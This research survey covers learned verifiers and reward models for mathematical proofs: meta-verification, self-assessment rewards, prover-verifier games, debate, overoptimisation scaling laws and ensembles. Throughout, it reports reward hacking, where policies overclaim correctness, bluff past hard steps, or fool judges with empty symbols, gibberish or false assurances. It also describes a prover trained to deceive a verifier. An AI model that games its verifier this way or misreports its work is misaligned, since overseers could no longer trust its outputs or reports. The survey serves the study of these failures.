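R_format is 1 if the output has the required form, R_score is 1 minus the difference between the verifier's mark and the expert's, and R_meta is the meta-verifier's rating of the analysis. In the induction example, the verifier that invents an objection now earns 1 × 1 × 0 = 0, even though its mark matches the expert's. A verifier that finds the real flaw but marks the proof 0.5 earns at most 0.5, because its mark is off by 0.5.

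The meta-verifier's average rating of the verifier's analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while the verifier's marks stayed equally accurate. But the verifier had been trained to raise those ratings, so new ratings from experts would be stronger evidence that it had stopped reporting flaws that don't exist.

A learned check on critiques can itself be exploited. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* describes a judge rewarded for finding the same faults as human critics. When the reward counted only how many of the critics' points it covered, the judge wrote far too many criticisms. The researchers then tried a measure that also penalised extra criticisms, and a learned model that rated the critiques. After long training, the judge began to repeat criticisms, and its reward for critiques rose while its reward for verdicts fell. The researchers responded by instructing the model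 that compared the critiques to check for repetition first.

Still, meta-verification has an advantage because confirming a stated flaw is easier than finding one. Showing CriticGPT's raters the known bug is appealing for the same reason. A meta-verifier only has to examine the line the verifier flagged, though it can't detect flaws the verifier never mentioned.

### Rewarding a candid self-assessment

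The verifier then served as the reward model for a policy that writes proofs. When Shao and colleagues asked the policy to write a proof and assess it in the same response, it tended to call the proof correct even when the verifier could easily find flaws. So they made the self-assessment part of the reward:

R = R_format · (0.76 · R_Y + 0.24 · R_Z)

R_Z = R_score(s′, s) · R_meta(Z)

Here R_Y is the verifier's mark for the proof, which is also s, and s′ is the mark that the policy gives itself. R_meta(Z) rates the written self-assessment Z. The table shows the reward when the format is right and that rating is 1:

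| Verifier's mark | Policy's own mark | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.76 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.62 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.24 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 |

The rewards for overclaiming would be lower in practice, since a self-assessment that misses the flaws should get a poor rating. Admitting a failed proof brings a reward of 0.24, which is enough to favour admitting the failure over hiding it, but far too little to favour writing a bad proof on purpose. The policy gets the highest reward by finding and fixing its own errors before it answers.

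For the hardest problems, the researchers started with 64 candidate proofs and checked each one 64 times. The policy then revised the best proofs using the objections those checks raised, stopping when a proof passed all 64 checks or after 16 rounds. Experts marked the final proofs. The model solved five of the six problems at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, an undergraduate competition where the best human score was 90. It also reached gold-medal level on the 2024 China Mathematical Olympiad.

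This is the strongest evidence for the method, because the search gave the policy many chances to find a wrong proof that the verifier would accept, yet proofs that passed all 64 checks held up when experts read them. But the result covers only 24 problems and doesn't separate the meta-verifier's contribution from that of a strong base model and a lot of computation. Some of the other reported gains, including those from repeated revision, rely on marks from DeepSeek's own verifier.

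### Where new labels come from

As the policy improves, its errors become harder to find, and the verifier needs new examples that include them. DeepSeek first had experts label such proofs with the help of several verifier analyses, then automated the labeling. The verifier writes several independent analyses of each new proof. When an analysis reports a flaw, the meta-verifier assesses that analysis several times, and it counts only if most assessments confirm it. The proof gets the lowest mark that any analysis gave it if enough confirmed analyses support that mark. If no flaw is confirmed, the proof gets a 1. DeepSeek sends unclear cases to experts or discards them.

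In the last two rounds of training, this procedure replaced human labels entirely. Shao and colleagues report that the automatic labels agreed well with expert judgments but give no figure. The ground truth therefore comes from experts at first and later from models that learned from them. Extra computation can find flaws that a single analysis would miss, but if neither model can recognise a type of flaw, the procedure labels proofs containing it as correct and the next verifier learns to accept them.

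Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues get labels from the proof checker Lean instead. A model, usually Claude Sonnet 5, writes a proof in prose and pairs each step with a formal version. Steps before the first failure in Lean are labelled correct, and all later ones incorrect. The verifier takes only the prose as input, so it can later judge proofs that nobody has formalised. The method produced 152,000 step labels without human annotation. A 4B verifier trained on them labelled every step correctly in 74.7% of 200 test proofs, compared with 60.3% for the same model trained on the contractors' labels from 2023.

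Those test proofs were labelled the same way as the training data, which favours the new verifier. It also did better on three of four outside tests but worse on the fourth, ProcessBench, where it scored 74.9 against 83.0. Larger general models still do better on hard proofs. On IMO-GradingBench, which contains human-graded solutions to olympiad problems, the small verifier scored 66.4 and Claude Fable 5.1 scored 85.4.

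Lean, the proof checker that produced the verifier's training labels, is much more reliable at confirming that a step is right than at showing that it is wrong. A step can fail because the formal code is faulty even when the mathematics is sound, so a second model has to decide which is at fault. In a blind audit, Claude Opus 5 disputed only 1 of 52 proofs labelled correct. But in each of the two largest classes of supposed mathematical error, it judged 13 of 30 flagged steps to be sound. Many of the steps the verifier was trained to treat as errors may therefore have been correct.

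### What rewarding reasons adds

*ADVANCEDMATHBENCH* (Kong, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested proof verification on undergraduate and doctoral mathematics. Experts annotated 888 model-written proofs, separating fatal errors from easily repaired ones. Frontier models often accepted invalid proofs. Claude Opus 4.8 accepted 96% of the valid proofs but rejected only 38% of the invalid ones. When a rejection counted only if it was for the right reason, the average rejection rate across models fell by 12 points, because models sometimes reached the correct verdict for the wrong reason.

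The researchers then trained a 35B verifier with GRPO. Their meta-verifier's task was easier than DeepSeek's because it compared each analysis with an expert's annotation of the same proof. Its verdicts matched human assessments 96.7% of the time. Comparing against annotations ties the reward closely to expert judgment, but it works only for proofs that an expert has already annotated.

The table shows results on 94 held-out proofs. Rows three to six each add one change to the row above. Balanced F1 is the harmonic mean of the two rates, so a verifier can't score well by accepting or rejecting everything.

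| Verifier | Valid proofs accepted | Invalid proofs rejected | Balanced F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 76.1% | 51.6% | 61.5 |
| Reward for the verdict only | 65.5% | 67.3% | 66.4 |
| Reward from the meta-verifier | 66.1% | 72.1% | 69.0 |
| More expert annotations | 56.8% | 79.8% | 66.4 |
| Repaired proofs added | 81.4% | 77.0% | 79.1 |
| Eight passes, all must accept | 79.4% | 85.0% | 82.1 |
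| GPT-5.5-xhigh, for comparison | 63.2% | 80.0% | 70.6 |

Rewarding good reasons also improved the verdicts, but the verifier rejected at most five more invalid proofs. Adding correct proofs to the training data made a much bigger difference. The experts had annotated mostly flawed proofs, which taught the verifier to reject too many proofs, so Kong and colleagues had models repair some of the flawed ones and kept the repaired proofs that DeepSeek-V4-Pro and GPT-5.5 judged correct. The final score of 82.1 is based only on verdicts. The test proofs were new to the verifier, but it may have trained on other proofs of the same problems, which would give it an advantage over GPT-5.5.

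### Requiring every pass to accept

The last step in that experiment accepts a proof only if eight separate passes of the verifier all accept it. Suppose one pass catches a particular flaw 30% of the time. If the passes are independent, the chance that at least one of eight catches it is:

1 − 0.7⁸ ≈ 94%

The same rule also rejects more valid proofs. If one pass wrongly rejects a valid proof 2% of the time, eight passes reject it 1 − 0.98⁸ ≈ 15% of the time. This is often a good trade. If 200 of 1,000 proofs are valid, one pass would accept 196 valid and 560 invalid proofs. Eight passes would accept about 170 valid and 46 invalid ones, raising precision from 26% to 79%.

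A majority vote would catch the flaw less often. With the same 30% chance per pass, at least five of eight independent passes would catch it only about 6% of the time. *Pessimistic Verification for Open-Ended Math Questions* (Huang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) found that majority voting made almost no difference on olympiad proofs, whereas rejecting a proof after any single objection gave steady gains.

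However, passes of the same model on the same proof are not independent. A model that lacks the knowledge to see a flaw will probably miss it every time. Suppose a verifier can detect only half of all flaws, and catches each of those 60% of the time. A single pass still catches 30% of flaws on average, but eight passes together catch only about 50%, and another hundred would add almost nothing. Correlation also limits how much extra passes increase wrong rejections. If the same 2% of good proofs are wrongly rejected on every pass, the rate stays at 2% however many passes there are.

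The figures from Kong and colleagues suggest that errors are strongly correlated across the eight passes. If the row before the last step describes a single pass, requiring all eight to accept a proof would, with independent errors, have cut the acceptance of valid proofs from 81.4% to about 19% and raised the rejection of invalid ones from 77.0% to nearly 100%. The actual figures were 79.4% and 85.0%. All eight passes still accepted 15% of the invalid proofs, and a policy could learn in training to write exactly this kind of proof.

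Checking different parts of a proof may reduce the overlap between passes. Huang and colleagues have a model check the whole proof, then each half, then smaller pieces, stopping as soon as it finds an error. With GPT-5-mini on 1,000 olympiad solutions, this raised the share of flawed proofs rejected from about 66% to 82%, but lowered the share of correct proofs accepted from 92% to 85%. The method also saves computation, which matters because DeepSeek runs 64 analyses of each of 64 proofs, or 4,096 in total, before any revision.

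Some of the correct proofs that the rule appears to reject were mislabeled by human graders. The researchers reviewed 20 proofs that GPT-5 had rejected and the graders had passed, and found that GPT-5 had identified a critical error in nine and a minor error in nine others. Of 20 such objections from a weaker model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, 18 were nonsense. Since one invented objection is enough to reject a proof, the rule suits verifiers whose objections are usually valid. Meta-verification could make the rule safer for weaker verifiers by discarding invalid objections.

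### Training against a deceptive prover

A verifier can also learn from wrong solutions that a model wrote to fool it. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained a large prover model to play two roles on school mathematics problems. The helpful prover tries to write correct solutions that a smaller verifier accepts, and the sneaky prover tries to write incorrect solutions that the verifier accepts.

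The verifier learns from pairs of solutions with the Bradley-Terry loss, just as an RLHF reward model does, but an answer key determines which solution is better. The prover then trains against the verifier. In the version that worked best, a solution with an above-average score gets a positive reward if its correctness matches the prover's role and a negative one otherwise. Solutions with below-average scores get a fixed penalty. In the next round, a new verifier trains on solutions from all earlier provers, including those that misled earlier verifiers.

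The verifier became harder to fool over the rounds, and larger verifiers resisted attacks for longer. After the first round, Kirchner and colleagues attacked a verifier a hundredth of the prover's size, and none of their attacks succeeded within 8,000 training steps. Verifiers that were much smaller, or as large as the prover, did not work well.

The researchers also gave contractors 45 seconds to judge each solution. When the prover trained only for correct answers, its solutions became harder for people to judge and eventually almost unintelligible. After several rounds of the game, the helpful prover's solutions were about as easy to judge as the untrained model's and were correct much more often. The sneaky prover's solutions became harder to judge, though that result comes from a pilot study with design flaws.

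Training for clarity reduced accuracy, an effect Kirchner's team call a legibility tax. Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, give the accuracy as 60% for the game and 80% for training on correctness alone. They propose training one model to solve the problem and a second, the translator, to rewrite the solution in a form that the verifier can check. When the solver is wrong, the translator loses reward for being convincing. Accuracy was 57.0% for their solver, 56.9% for the translated solutions and 22.3% for their version of the original game. Separating the two roles seems to remove the tax, but they used small, old models and did not test whether people found the translations clearer.

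Both versions take their ground truth from answer keys, so they don't depend on what raters find convincing. But they count a right answer with faulty reasoning as correct, the problem that led DeepSeek to use expert-marked proofs. A deceptive prover could in principle train against labels from experts or Lean, but someone would have to label its new proofs in every round.

### Debate

In debate, which Irving and colleagues proposed in 2018, two models argue for different answers and a judge picks the winner. Ideally, each model exposes the other's errors, so the judge only needs to recognise errors that have been pointed out. In the prover-verifier game, by contrast, the verifier sees one solution at a time.

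Early results on debate were mixed, according to Kirchner and colleagues. In 2022, Parrish and colleagues found that debates between people did not make judges with little time more accurate. In 2023, Michael and colleagues found that human judges did better with a debate than with a single adviser who argued for the wrong answer half the time. Also in 2023, Radhakrishnan trained both debaters and judges, which made the debaters more convincing and the judges more accurate. In 2024, Khan and colleagues found that models optimised only to persuade, without correctness labels, could still help less expert judges, both human and AI.

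That last result is the most relevant to RLHF, because a reward for persuading the judge is close to a preference score. In a debate, though, an opponent has a reason to point out anything false. This protects against convincing errors only if the judge can tell real objections from invented ones, which is what DeepSeek trained its meta-verifier to do. Most of these experiments used questions about a short story, where a debater could support a claim with a verified quotation. In a long proof, a quotation can show the judge which step is in dispute, but the judge still has to work out whether that step follows from the ones before it.

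## How far a learned score can be optimised before quality falls

Every learned score has errors, and a policy that trains against it for long enough tends to exploit them. Critics of RLHF conclude that exploitation is inevitable, while defenders reply that a developer can stop training in time or collect enough comparisons to make the errors rare. DeepSeek limited its preference rewards to 400 steps after seeing a policy exploit a helpfulness reward model, but one observation doesn't show how far a learned score can be optimised before quality falls, or what would change that.

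### A large reward model in place of people

To find the limit, researchers have to measure true quality repeatedly during training, and human ratings are too expensive for that. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) replaced human raters with a 6-billion-parameter reward model from Ouyang and colleagues. They treated its score, which they called the gold reward, as the true quality. They used this model to label 100,000 pairs of answers, then trained smaller reward models, called proxies, on 90% of those labels. The proxies had between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. Gao and colleagues then optimised against a proxy and tracked the gold reward.

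They optimised in two ways. In best-of-n selection, the policy writes n answers and the proxy's favourite is the output. In reinforcement learning, training changes the policy itself. Either way, the proxy score kept climbing while the gold reward rose and then fell. Two simple curves fit the gold reward well. If d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, the gain in gold reward is:

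best-of-n: d(a − b · d)

reinforcement learning: d(a − b · log d)

The coefficient a sets how much optimisation improves quality at first, and b sets how quickly the proxy's errors reduce that gain. Both depend on the optimisation method and the proxy.

Suppose, for illustration, that a = 1 and b = 0.1 for best-of-n. The gain is then d − 0.1d², which peaks at 2.5 when d = 5, a KL divergence of 25 nats (the unit for KL divergence with natural logarithms). The gain falls to zero at d = 10, or 100 nats. Choosing among n answers gives a KL divergence of about log n − 1 nats, so reaching even 25 nats would take some 200 billion answers, which is impossible in practice. Gao and colleagues chose their formula using up to 1,000 answers per prompt, about 6 nats, and it then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000, about 10 nats.

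For reinforcement learning with a = 1 and b = 0.4, the gain peaks at a KL divergence of about 20 nats and disappears at about 148. The decline is more gradual than for best-of-n, where the gain always disappears at four times the KL divergence of the peak. Reinforcement learning also uses far more KL divergence for the same improvement, so a safe limit for one method is of little help in choosing a limit for the other.

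Larger proxies had a smaller b, so they could be optimised further before their errors outweighed the gains. Training on more comparisons also helped, although proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 were barely better than chance. Quadrupling the number of comparisons made a clear difference, but repeating the same ones four times had no benefit.

A policy with 6 billion parameters gained less from optimisation than one with 1.2 billion, but its gold reward peaked at almost the same KL divergence. When Raychev and colleagues trained policies to write stories against a judge that reasons, the larger policies peaked earlier. The two smallest peaked near the end of about 460 training steps, the 4B policy at around step 320, and the 8B policy at around step 130. The two results may be compatible, because the first is measured in KL divergence and the second in training steps. Still, a stopping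 point chosen for one policy may not be safe for a larger one.

### Why quality falls instead of levelling off

Optimising an imperfect score doesn't have to make a policy worse. Suppose the proxy score is the gold reward plus independent noise, and the reward and noise are normally distributed with the same variance. Gao and colleagues prove that, on average, half of any gain in the proxy score is then a gain in gold reward. An answer that scores 4 points above average on the proxy has an expected gold reward 2 points above average. Selecting harder on the proxy would therefore never lower the expected gold reward.

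Since the gold reward did fall, they mostly blame a different kind of error. As the policy changes, it writes answers unlike any in the proxy's training data, and patterns from that data no longer hold. If longer answers were better throughout the comparisons, the proxy keeps rewarding length well after it stops helping.

Whether quality must eventually fall depends on how the reward model's errors are distributed. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove that if the errors are light-tailed (very large ones are extremely rare), optimal policies reach arbitrarily high true quality as the KL penalty is relaxed. If the errors are heavy-tailed, some policies earn arbitrarily high reward while being no more useful than the starting model. The reward models they measured looked light-tailed, but they warn that future ones may not be.

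Khalaf and colleagues prove that true reward inevitably declines when a proxy is optimised aggressively. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues, 2026) cites this proof and gives its own formula for the size of the loss. Developers cannot use either theorem to predict how a particular reward model will err on answers that nobody has compared yet. In simulations, training for long enough against a single fixed reward model usually does lower true reward, so it is reasonable to assume a decline in that case, although it is not certain.

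### What more comparisons can buy

Gao and colleagues found no clean rule for how their coefficients depend on the amount of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, derive one from a simplified model. There is a large pool of possible answers, and each has a true reward drawn independently from a normal distribution. A prompt makes a random fraction of the pool relevant, and a policy picks one relevant answer after seeing the comparisons. Its average gain over a policy that knows nothing about the rewards is at most:

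gain ≤ σ · √(2 · min(K, log(1 + 2pM)))

Here σ is the standard deviation of the true rewards, K is the divergence budget (the largest allowed KL divergence from the starting policy), M is the number of comparisons, and p is the fraction of answers that suit a given prompt.

The proof combines two limits, and the lower one applies. The first comes from the budget. Aouad and colleagues show that a policy within K nats of one that ignores the rewards can raise the average of a normally distributed reward by at most σ√(2K), even if every reward is known exactly. The second comes from the data. M comparisons involve at most 2M answers, and on average at most 2pM of them suit the prompt. The comparisons give no information about any other answer, so the expected reward from those is only average. At best, the policy picks the top answer out of roughly 2pM, and the highest of N draws from a normal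 distribution exceeds the mean by at most σ√(2 log N) on average.

The logarithm makes extra data a poor bargain. If p = 0.01, the ceilings are:

| Comparisons | Budget at which the data become the limit | Ceiling on the gain |
|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | 4.1 nats | 2.87σ |
| 30,000 | 6.4 nats | 3.58σ |
| 300,000 | 8.7 nats | 4.17σ |
| 600,000 | 9.4 nats | 4.33σ |
| 3,000,000 | 11.0 nats | 4.69σ |

Doubling the number of comparisons from 300,000 to 600,000 raises the ceiling by only 4%, and reaching 5σ would take more than 13 million. The table also suggests how far to let the policy move. With 300,000 comparisons, a policy that moves less than 8.7 nats leaves some of the possible gain unused, and moving further gives the policy more room to exploit the proxy's errors without raising the ceiling.

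To test the rule, Aouad and colleagues used a 70B reward model as the gold standard and trained proxies of 0.6B, 1.7B and 4B parameters on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. They used each proxy to choose among up to 8,192 answers to each of 128 new prompts, and recorded the highest gold reward reached. A straight line in √(log M) explained 97% to 99% of the variation in those peaks when the labels always followed the gold score, and about 95% to 96% when the labels were noisy. Results were similar when they reweighted the answers as an ideal KL-penalised policy would.

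The exact formula is less certain than those percentages suggest. For the smallest proxy, a linear function of log M fitted almost as well, at 99.0% against 99.2%, and slightly better with noisy labels. But growth proportional to M or its square root fitted much worse, at 57% and 80% respectively, so the main conclusion that returns diminish steeply seems to hold for this setup. The experiment didn't train any policies, and the labels came from a model, not from people.

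The theory also makes the strong assumption that answers have nothing in common. A person who learns from one comparison that dividing by zero ruins a proof can reject thousands of other proofs for the same reason. The theory represents this kind of generalisation only through p. A reward model that learned general rules of validity could get much more from each comparison than the formula allows, though the experiment gives no sign that the proxies did.

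### KL penalties and early stopping

A KL penalty limits how far the policy moves but doesn't correct errors in the score. Monteiro Paes and colleagues show that the loss from an error grows exponentially with the size of the error divided by the penalty coefficient β. If the proxy overrates one type of answer by 1 point, the optimal policy at β = 0.1 favours that type by an extra factor of about 22,000.

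The penalty also does little to prevent an exploit that the starting policy already uses occasionally. Suppose 1% of the starting policy's proofs bluff by skipping the hard step with "clearly". A policy that always bluffs, and otherwise writes as before, is only log(100) ≈ 4.6 nats away, which is within every budget in the table above except the smallest.

Gao and colleagues found that gold reward at a given distance from the starting policy was the same with or without a KL penalty, so the penalty had the same effect as stopping early. They caution that this may depend on their training settings. A strong penalty can even lower the peak gold rating a policy reaches. When Raychev and colleagues lowered the penalty coefficient β from 0.1 to 0.002 in a related training method, the peak rose from 357 to 1,122.

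Early stopping takes fewer resources, and it works well in simulation because researchers can see the gold reward. A developer sees only the proxy score, which keeps rising after quality peaks. Stopping in time therefore requires a measure of quality that is independent of both the reward model and its training data. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) evaluated their policies with a large reward model trained on the same preference data as the reward models being optimised, and again with a general language model not trained on that data. The general model revealed more reward hacking.

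The budget rule from Aouad and colleagues needs no monitoring. It requires a value for p, which nobody knows, but the budget depends on p only logarithmically. With 300,000 comparisons, raising p from 0.001 to 0.1 increases the budget only from 6.4 to 11 nats. The bigger problem is that the supporting experiment used selection and reweighting rather than reinforcement learning, which gains so much less per nat that the same budget might stop it long before it had improved much.

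### Ensembles and pessimistic scores

If reward models make different mistakes, a developer can train several and distrust any answer on which they disagree. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste et al., 2023) compares three ways to combine the scores. Suppose five reward models score an exploitative answer at 1.0, 1.2, 0.9, 1.1 and 4.8, and all five score an honest answer at 1.5. The exploitative answer wins on the average score, 1.8 to 1.5, but loses if each answer is judged by its lowest score.

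| Method | Exploitative answer | Honest answer |
|---|---|---|
| Average of the scores | 1.80 | 1.50 |
| Lowest score | 0.90 | 1.50 |
| Average minus half the variance | 0.67 | 1.50 |

The average still favours the exploit because one model was badly fooled. The other two methods are pessimistic, and both favour the honest answer.

Coste and colleagues used a 7B gold model and flipped a quarter of the labels in some runs to imitate disagreement between human raters. With either pessimistic method, they saw no overoptimisation in best-of-n selection with up to 12,500 answers, whereas plain averaging led to overoptimisation when the labels were noisy. In reinforcement learning, the pessimistic ensembles still needed a KL penalty, but a coefficient of 0.01 was enough and did not noticeably reduce performance. A single reward model needed a coefficient of 0.2, which reduced its performance considerably.

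This is the most encouraging result for any of the remedies, but it came from simulated labels. Eisenstein and colleagues used human preferences and got less encouraging results. In some of their ensembles, the members shared a pretrained language model and differed only in the final training on preferences, as in the work of Coste and colleagues. In others, each member started from its own pretrained model. When the best of 64 summaries was chosen by a single reward model, it beat the starting policy's summary 85.3% of the time, compared with 87.3% for an ensemble with shared pretraining and 90% for one with separate pretraining. With separate pretraining, gold reward also fell much less often during reinforcement learning, but this option requires by far the most compute. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) reports that one reward model with three output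 layers, which needs much less compute, performed about as well as three separate models, though members that share nearly all their parameters probably share many of their mistakes.

Pessimistic scoring can also mislead because preference training doesn't fix a zero point, so the lowest score in an ensemble may simply come from whichever member scores everything lower. To address this, Eisenstein and colleagues added a term to the loss that pulls the scores in each pair of responses towards zero.

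No way of combining scores helps when all the ensemble's members are wrong in the same direction. In the dialogue task, about 8% of the answers in the preference data were lists, but after training against an ensemble, about half of the policy's answers were lists. Summaries doubled in length. Every member gave these features high scores, so the ensemble had no disagreement to penalise. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that members disagree about answers near the borderline between good and bad, but can all extrapolate in the same mistaken way far from the training data. Monteiro Paes and colleagues reach the same conclusion mathematically. As an ensemble grows, independent errors cancel out, and the policy converges to one determined by the members' average score, including any bias they share.

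Eisenstein and colleagues report the least encouraging results, on the task closest to verification. They trained reward models to judge whether a summary follows from its source, which is more a question of fact than taste. The policies learned to write shorter summaries with fewer numbers, since these contain fewer claims that could be wrong. Ensembles helped only slightly, and pretraining their members separately made little difference, apparently because every reward model gave such summaries high scores.

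### Retraining on fresh outputs

The other remedies keep the reward model as it is. A developer can instead collect new comparisons on the policy's latest answers and train a new reward model, so that the answers it has to score are familiar again. Gao and colleagues estimate the benefit from their curve for reinforcement learning. If k rounds each cover an equal share of the distance d, the final gain rises by:

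b · d · log k

With a = 1, b = 0.4 and d = 10, a single round ends well past its peak, with a gain of 0.8. Four rounds with d = 2.5 each give a total gain of 6.3. The estimate assumes a and b stay the same in every round, and Gao and colleagues expect it to fail when the rounds are too short.

In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) ran four rounds of RLHF with small models and a 7B gold reward model. In the first round, gold reward fell below its starting level once the policy's KL divergence from its starting point exceeded about 200 nats. By the fourth round, gold reward stayed positive even at high KL divergence, however they combined the old and new data. Training each new reward model on all the comparisons so far worked best. Most of the improvement came within three rounds, and a small amount of overoptimisation remained after the fourth.

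They also found that a policy that had overoptimised in an early round was hard to repair by continuing to train it, as the formula assumes. When each round continued from the previous policy, the average gold reward never got above zero in the third and fourth rounds. Starting again from the original policy each time was the most reliable approach, but it throws away the progress made in earlier rounds. Optimisation therefore still has to stop before quality falls, even with retraining.

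Retraining the reward model on new comparisons also works only if the new labels are right. In a simulation, the gold model is correct by definition, however strange the policy's answers become, but human raters can be wrong. If the policy has learned to write proofs whose errors raters miss, they will miss those errors in the new comparisons too, and the next reward model will learn to score such proofs highly. Extra rounds can't fix this, because Lang and colleagues' proof that RLHF favours what looks best to the rater holds even with unlimited data.

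### When the gold standard is also a preference score

An example from Gao and colleagues illustrates a limit of this whole line of research, which is that the gold reward can be higher for a wrong answer than for the right one. They asked a policy "What is full of holes but still holds water?" and used a small proxy reward model to select among its answers. The answer selected from 10 was "A sponge", which is correct and has a gold reward of 0.48. The answer selected from 100 was a muddled description of a tornado with a gold reward of −0.34, which looks like ordinary overoptimisation. But the answer selected from 30,000 was a wrong one about potholes that damage passing vehicles, and its gold reward was 0.55.

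The gold models in these studies are all learned, most of them from preferences. The curves therefore show how far a policy drifts from a larger model's preferences, not how many correct answers it loses. Gao and colleagues note that their setup leaves out any gap between the labels and what people want. That gap is the main worry for verification. Correctness could fall while the gold reward still rises, or hold steady while the gold reward falls because the answers have become ugly. In one of the story-writing runs by Raychev and colleagues, 94% of the outputs opened with the same line when the gold rating was highest.

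About 40% of the prompts that Aouad and colleagues used concerned coding or mathematics, but they scored the answers with a preference model instead of running the code or checking the results against a key. The scores therefore didn't directly measure correctness. Their finding that returns on data diminish may still apply to correctness, or correctness labels may teach rules that generalise better than preferences do.

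Researchers could measure how far a learned verifier can be optimised before correctness falls by repeating the experiment of Gao and colleagues with Lean or an answer key as the gold standard. They would train proxies of different sizes on its labels, optimise against each one, and record the share of correct answers as optimisation proceeds. Existing work covers parts of this. Lightman and colleagues measured real correctness when they selected among up to 1,860 solutions, but that is only about 6.5 nats of optimisation. Tiwari and colleagues measured it during reinforcement learning and saw accuracy fall to zero, but they used two ready-made verifiers and a very weak policy, so we can't tell from their results how much a larger verifier or more labels would have delayed the collapse.

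## Whether a more accurate verifier is harder to exploit

A more accurate verifier makes fewer errors, so it should give a policy less to exploit, and some of the evidence supports this. Gao and colleagues found that larger reward models withstood more optimisation. Mahmoud and colleagues found that the policies they trained exploited a weak rubric judge far more than a strong one.

A verifier's accuracy is an average over a fixed set of answers, but a policy in training produces answers outside that set. Suppose verifier A accepts a random 5% of wrong answers. Verifier B accepts only 1% of the wrong answers in a test set, but it also accepts any answer that consists of a single bracket, which the test set doesn't include. B does better on the test, but a policy that can't solve the problems can get a reward of 1 from B by writing a bracket every time. From A, it gets an average reward of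 0.05 whatever it writes.

Four recent studies bear on which kind of verifier developers actually have, and at first sight they conflict.

### A better verifier that failed in training

Even in mathematics, where a program can compare a final answer with an answer key, developers have a reason to want a learned verifier. In *Pitfalls of Rule- and Model-based Verifiers*, Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) tested three popular rule-based checkers on answers to problems from four training sets. GPT-4o supplied the reference verdicts, and two people who re-marked 200 of them nearly always agreed with it. More than 99% of the answers the checkers passed were correct. But on average they passed only about 86% of the correct answers, and on one of the harder sets only 78%. Fixed rules easily miss that "3 hours" and "180 minutes" are the same answer. The checkers also rejected a larger share of correct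 answers from stronger models, which solve more of the problems whose answers are hard to match by rule.

Huang and colleagues therefore had a small language model recheck every answer that the rules rejected. With an ordinary 1.5B DeepSeek model as the checker, a 7B policy averaged 58.3% on six mathematics tests, compared with 55.1% when trained with the rules alone. When GPT-4o marked the tests, the gain was 2 points instead of 3.

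Next they fine-tuned the small model to be a better verifier. On the answers that the rules had rejected, its precision rose from 0.68 to 0.73 and its recall from 0.49 to 0.62. Training looked normal for about 450 iterations. Then the reward jumped, but GPT-4o's marks for the same policy did not. The policy had learned to answer with a single symbol, such as an opening bracket, or with long stretches of gibberish. Its accuracy then collapsed. Training against the original, less accurate model produced no such jump or collapse.

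To see how common the weakness was, Huang and colleagues wrote 13 kinds of fake answer and counted how often each verifier accepted them. The table shows three kinds, including false assurances such as "As an AI assistant, I know the answer is correct."

| Verifier | Precision | Recall | False assurances accepted | Empty symbols accepted | Gibberish accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original 1.5B model | 0.68 | 0.49 | 21.7% | 23.6% | 20.8% |
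| The same model, fine-tuned | 0.73 | 0.62 | 35.0% | 29.5% | 10.6% |
| General-verifier, 1.5B | 0.90 | 0.86 | 22.1% | 5.9% | 18.1% |
| xVerify, 3B | 0.90 | 0.78 | 0.2% | 0.2% | 0.0% |
| xVerify, 0.5B | 0.79 | 0.62 | 0.0% | 0.2% | 0.2% |

General-verifier and the larger xVerify have the same precision on real answers, but one accepts a fifth of the false assurances and the other accepts almost none. Precision on real answers is therefore a weak predictor of whether a verifier will resist fake ones.

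Acceptance rates for fake answers don't predict exploitation in training very well either. The original verifier accepted nearly a quarter of the empty symbols, but the policy never learned to use them. Fine-tuning halved the verifier's acceptance of gibberish, yet the policy still exploited gibberish. Some exploitation may have gone undetected in the other runs, because GPT-4o was used to check them and sometimes accepts empty answers too. However, the policy's accuracy on the mathematics tests held up in those runs, so large-scale exploitation is unlikely.

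### Answers with no content

Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, found the same weakness in much larger judges. They noticed it when a training run collapsed. The judge, Qwen2.5-72B, had the reference answer in its prompt and only had to decide whether the policy's answer matched. The policy's answers shrank to fewer than 30 tokens and contained only openings such as "Solution" or "Thought process:", but the judge kept marking them correct.

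They then tried ten such answers on five sets of questions. Some were openings in various languages, some were punctuation marks, and one was a blank space. VerifyBench, in the second column, is a public test of judges that compare an answer with a reference.

| Judge | Accuracy on VerifyBench | Empty answers accepted, average | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 89.1% | 12.6% | 31.0% |
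| LLaMA3-70B | 92.5% | 80.6% | 95.1% |
| GPT-4o | 94.2% | 14.6% | 53.6% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 94.3% | 66.8% | 90.9% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 95.0% | 12.4% | 57.7% |
| OpenAI o1 | 95.7% | 6.0% | 37.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, trained to verify | 95.0% | 1.1% | 11.5% |
| The same, with truncated answers added | 94.5% | 0.1% | 2.9% |

The judges are from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may do better, but that doesn't affect the comparison within the table. The 72B Qwen model is 5 points more accurate than the 7B model and about five times as likely to accept an empty answer. Zhao and colleagues found no steady trend with model size. The smallest Qwen model accepted the fewest empty answers, but its verdicts barely agreed with human ones.

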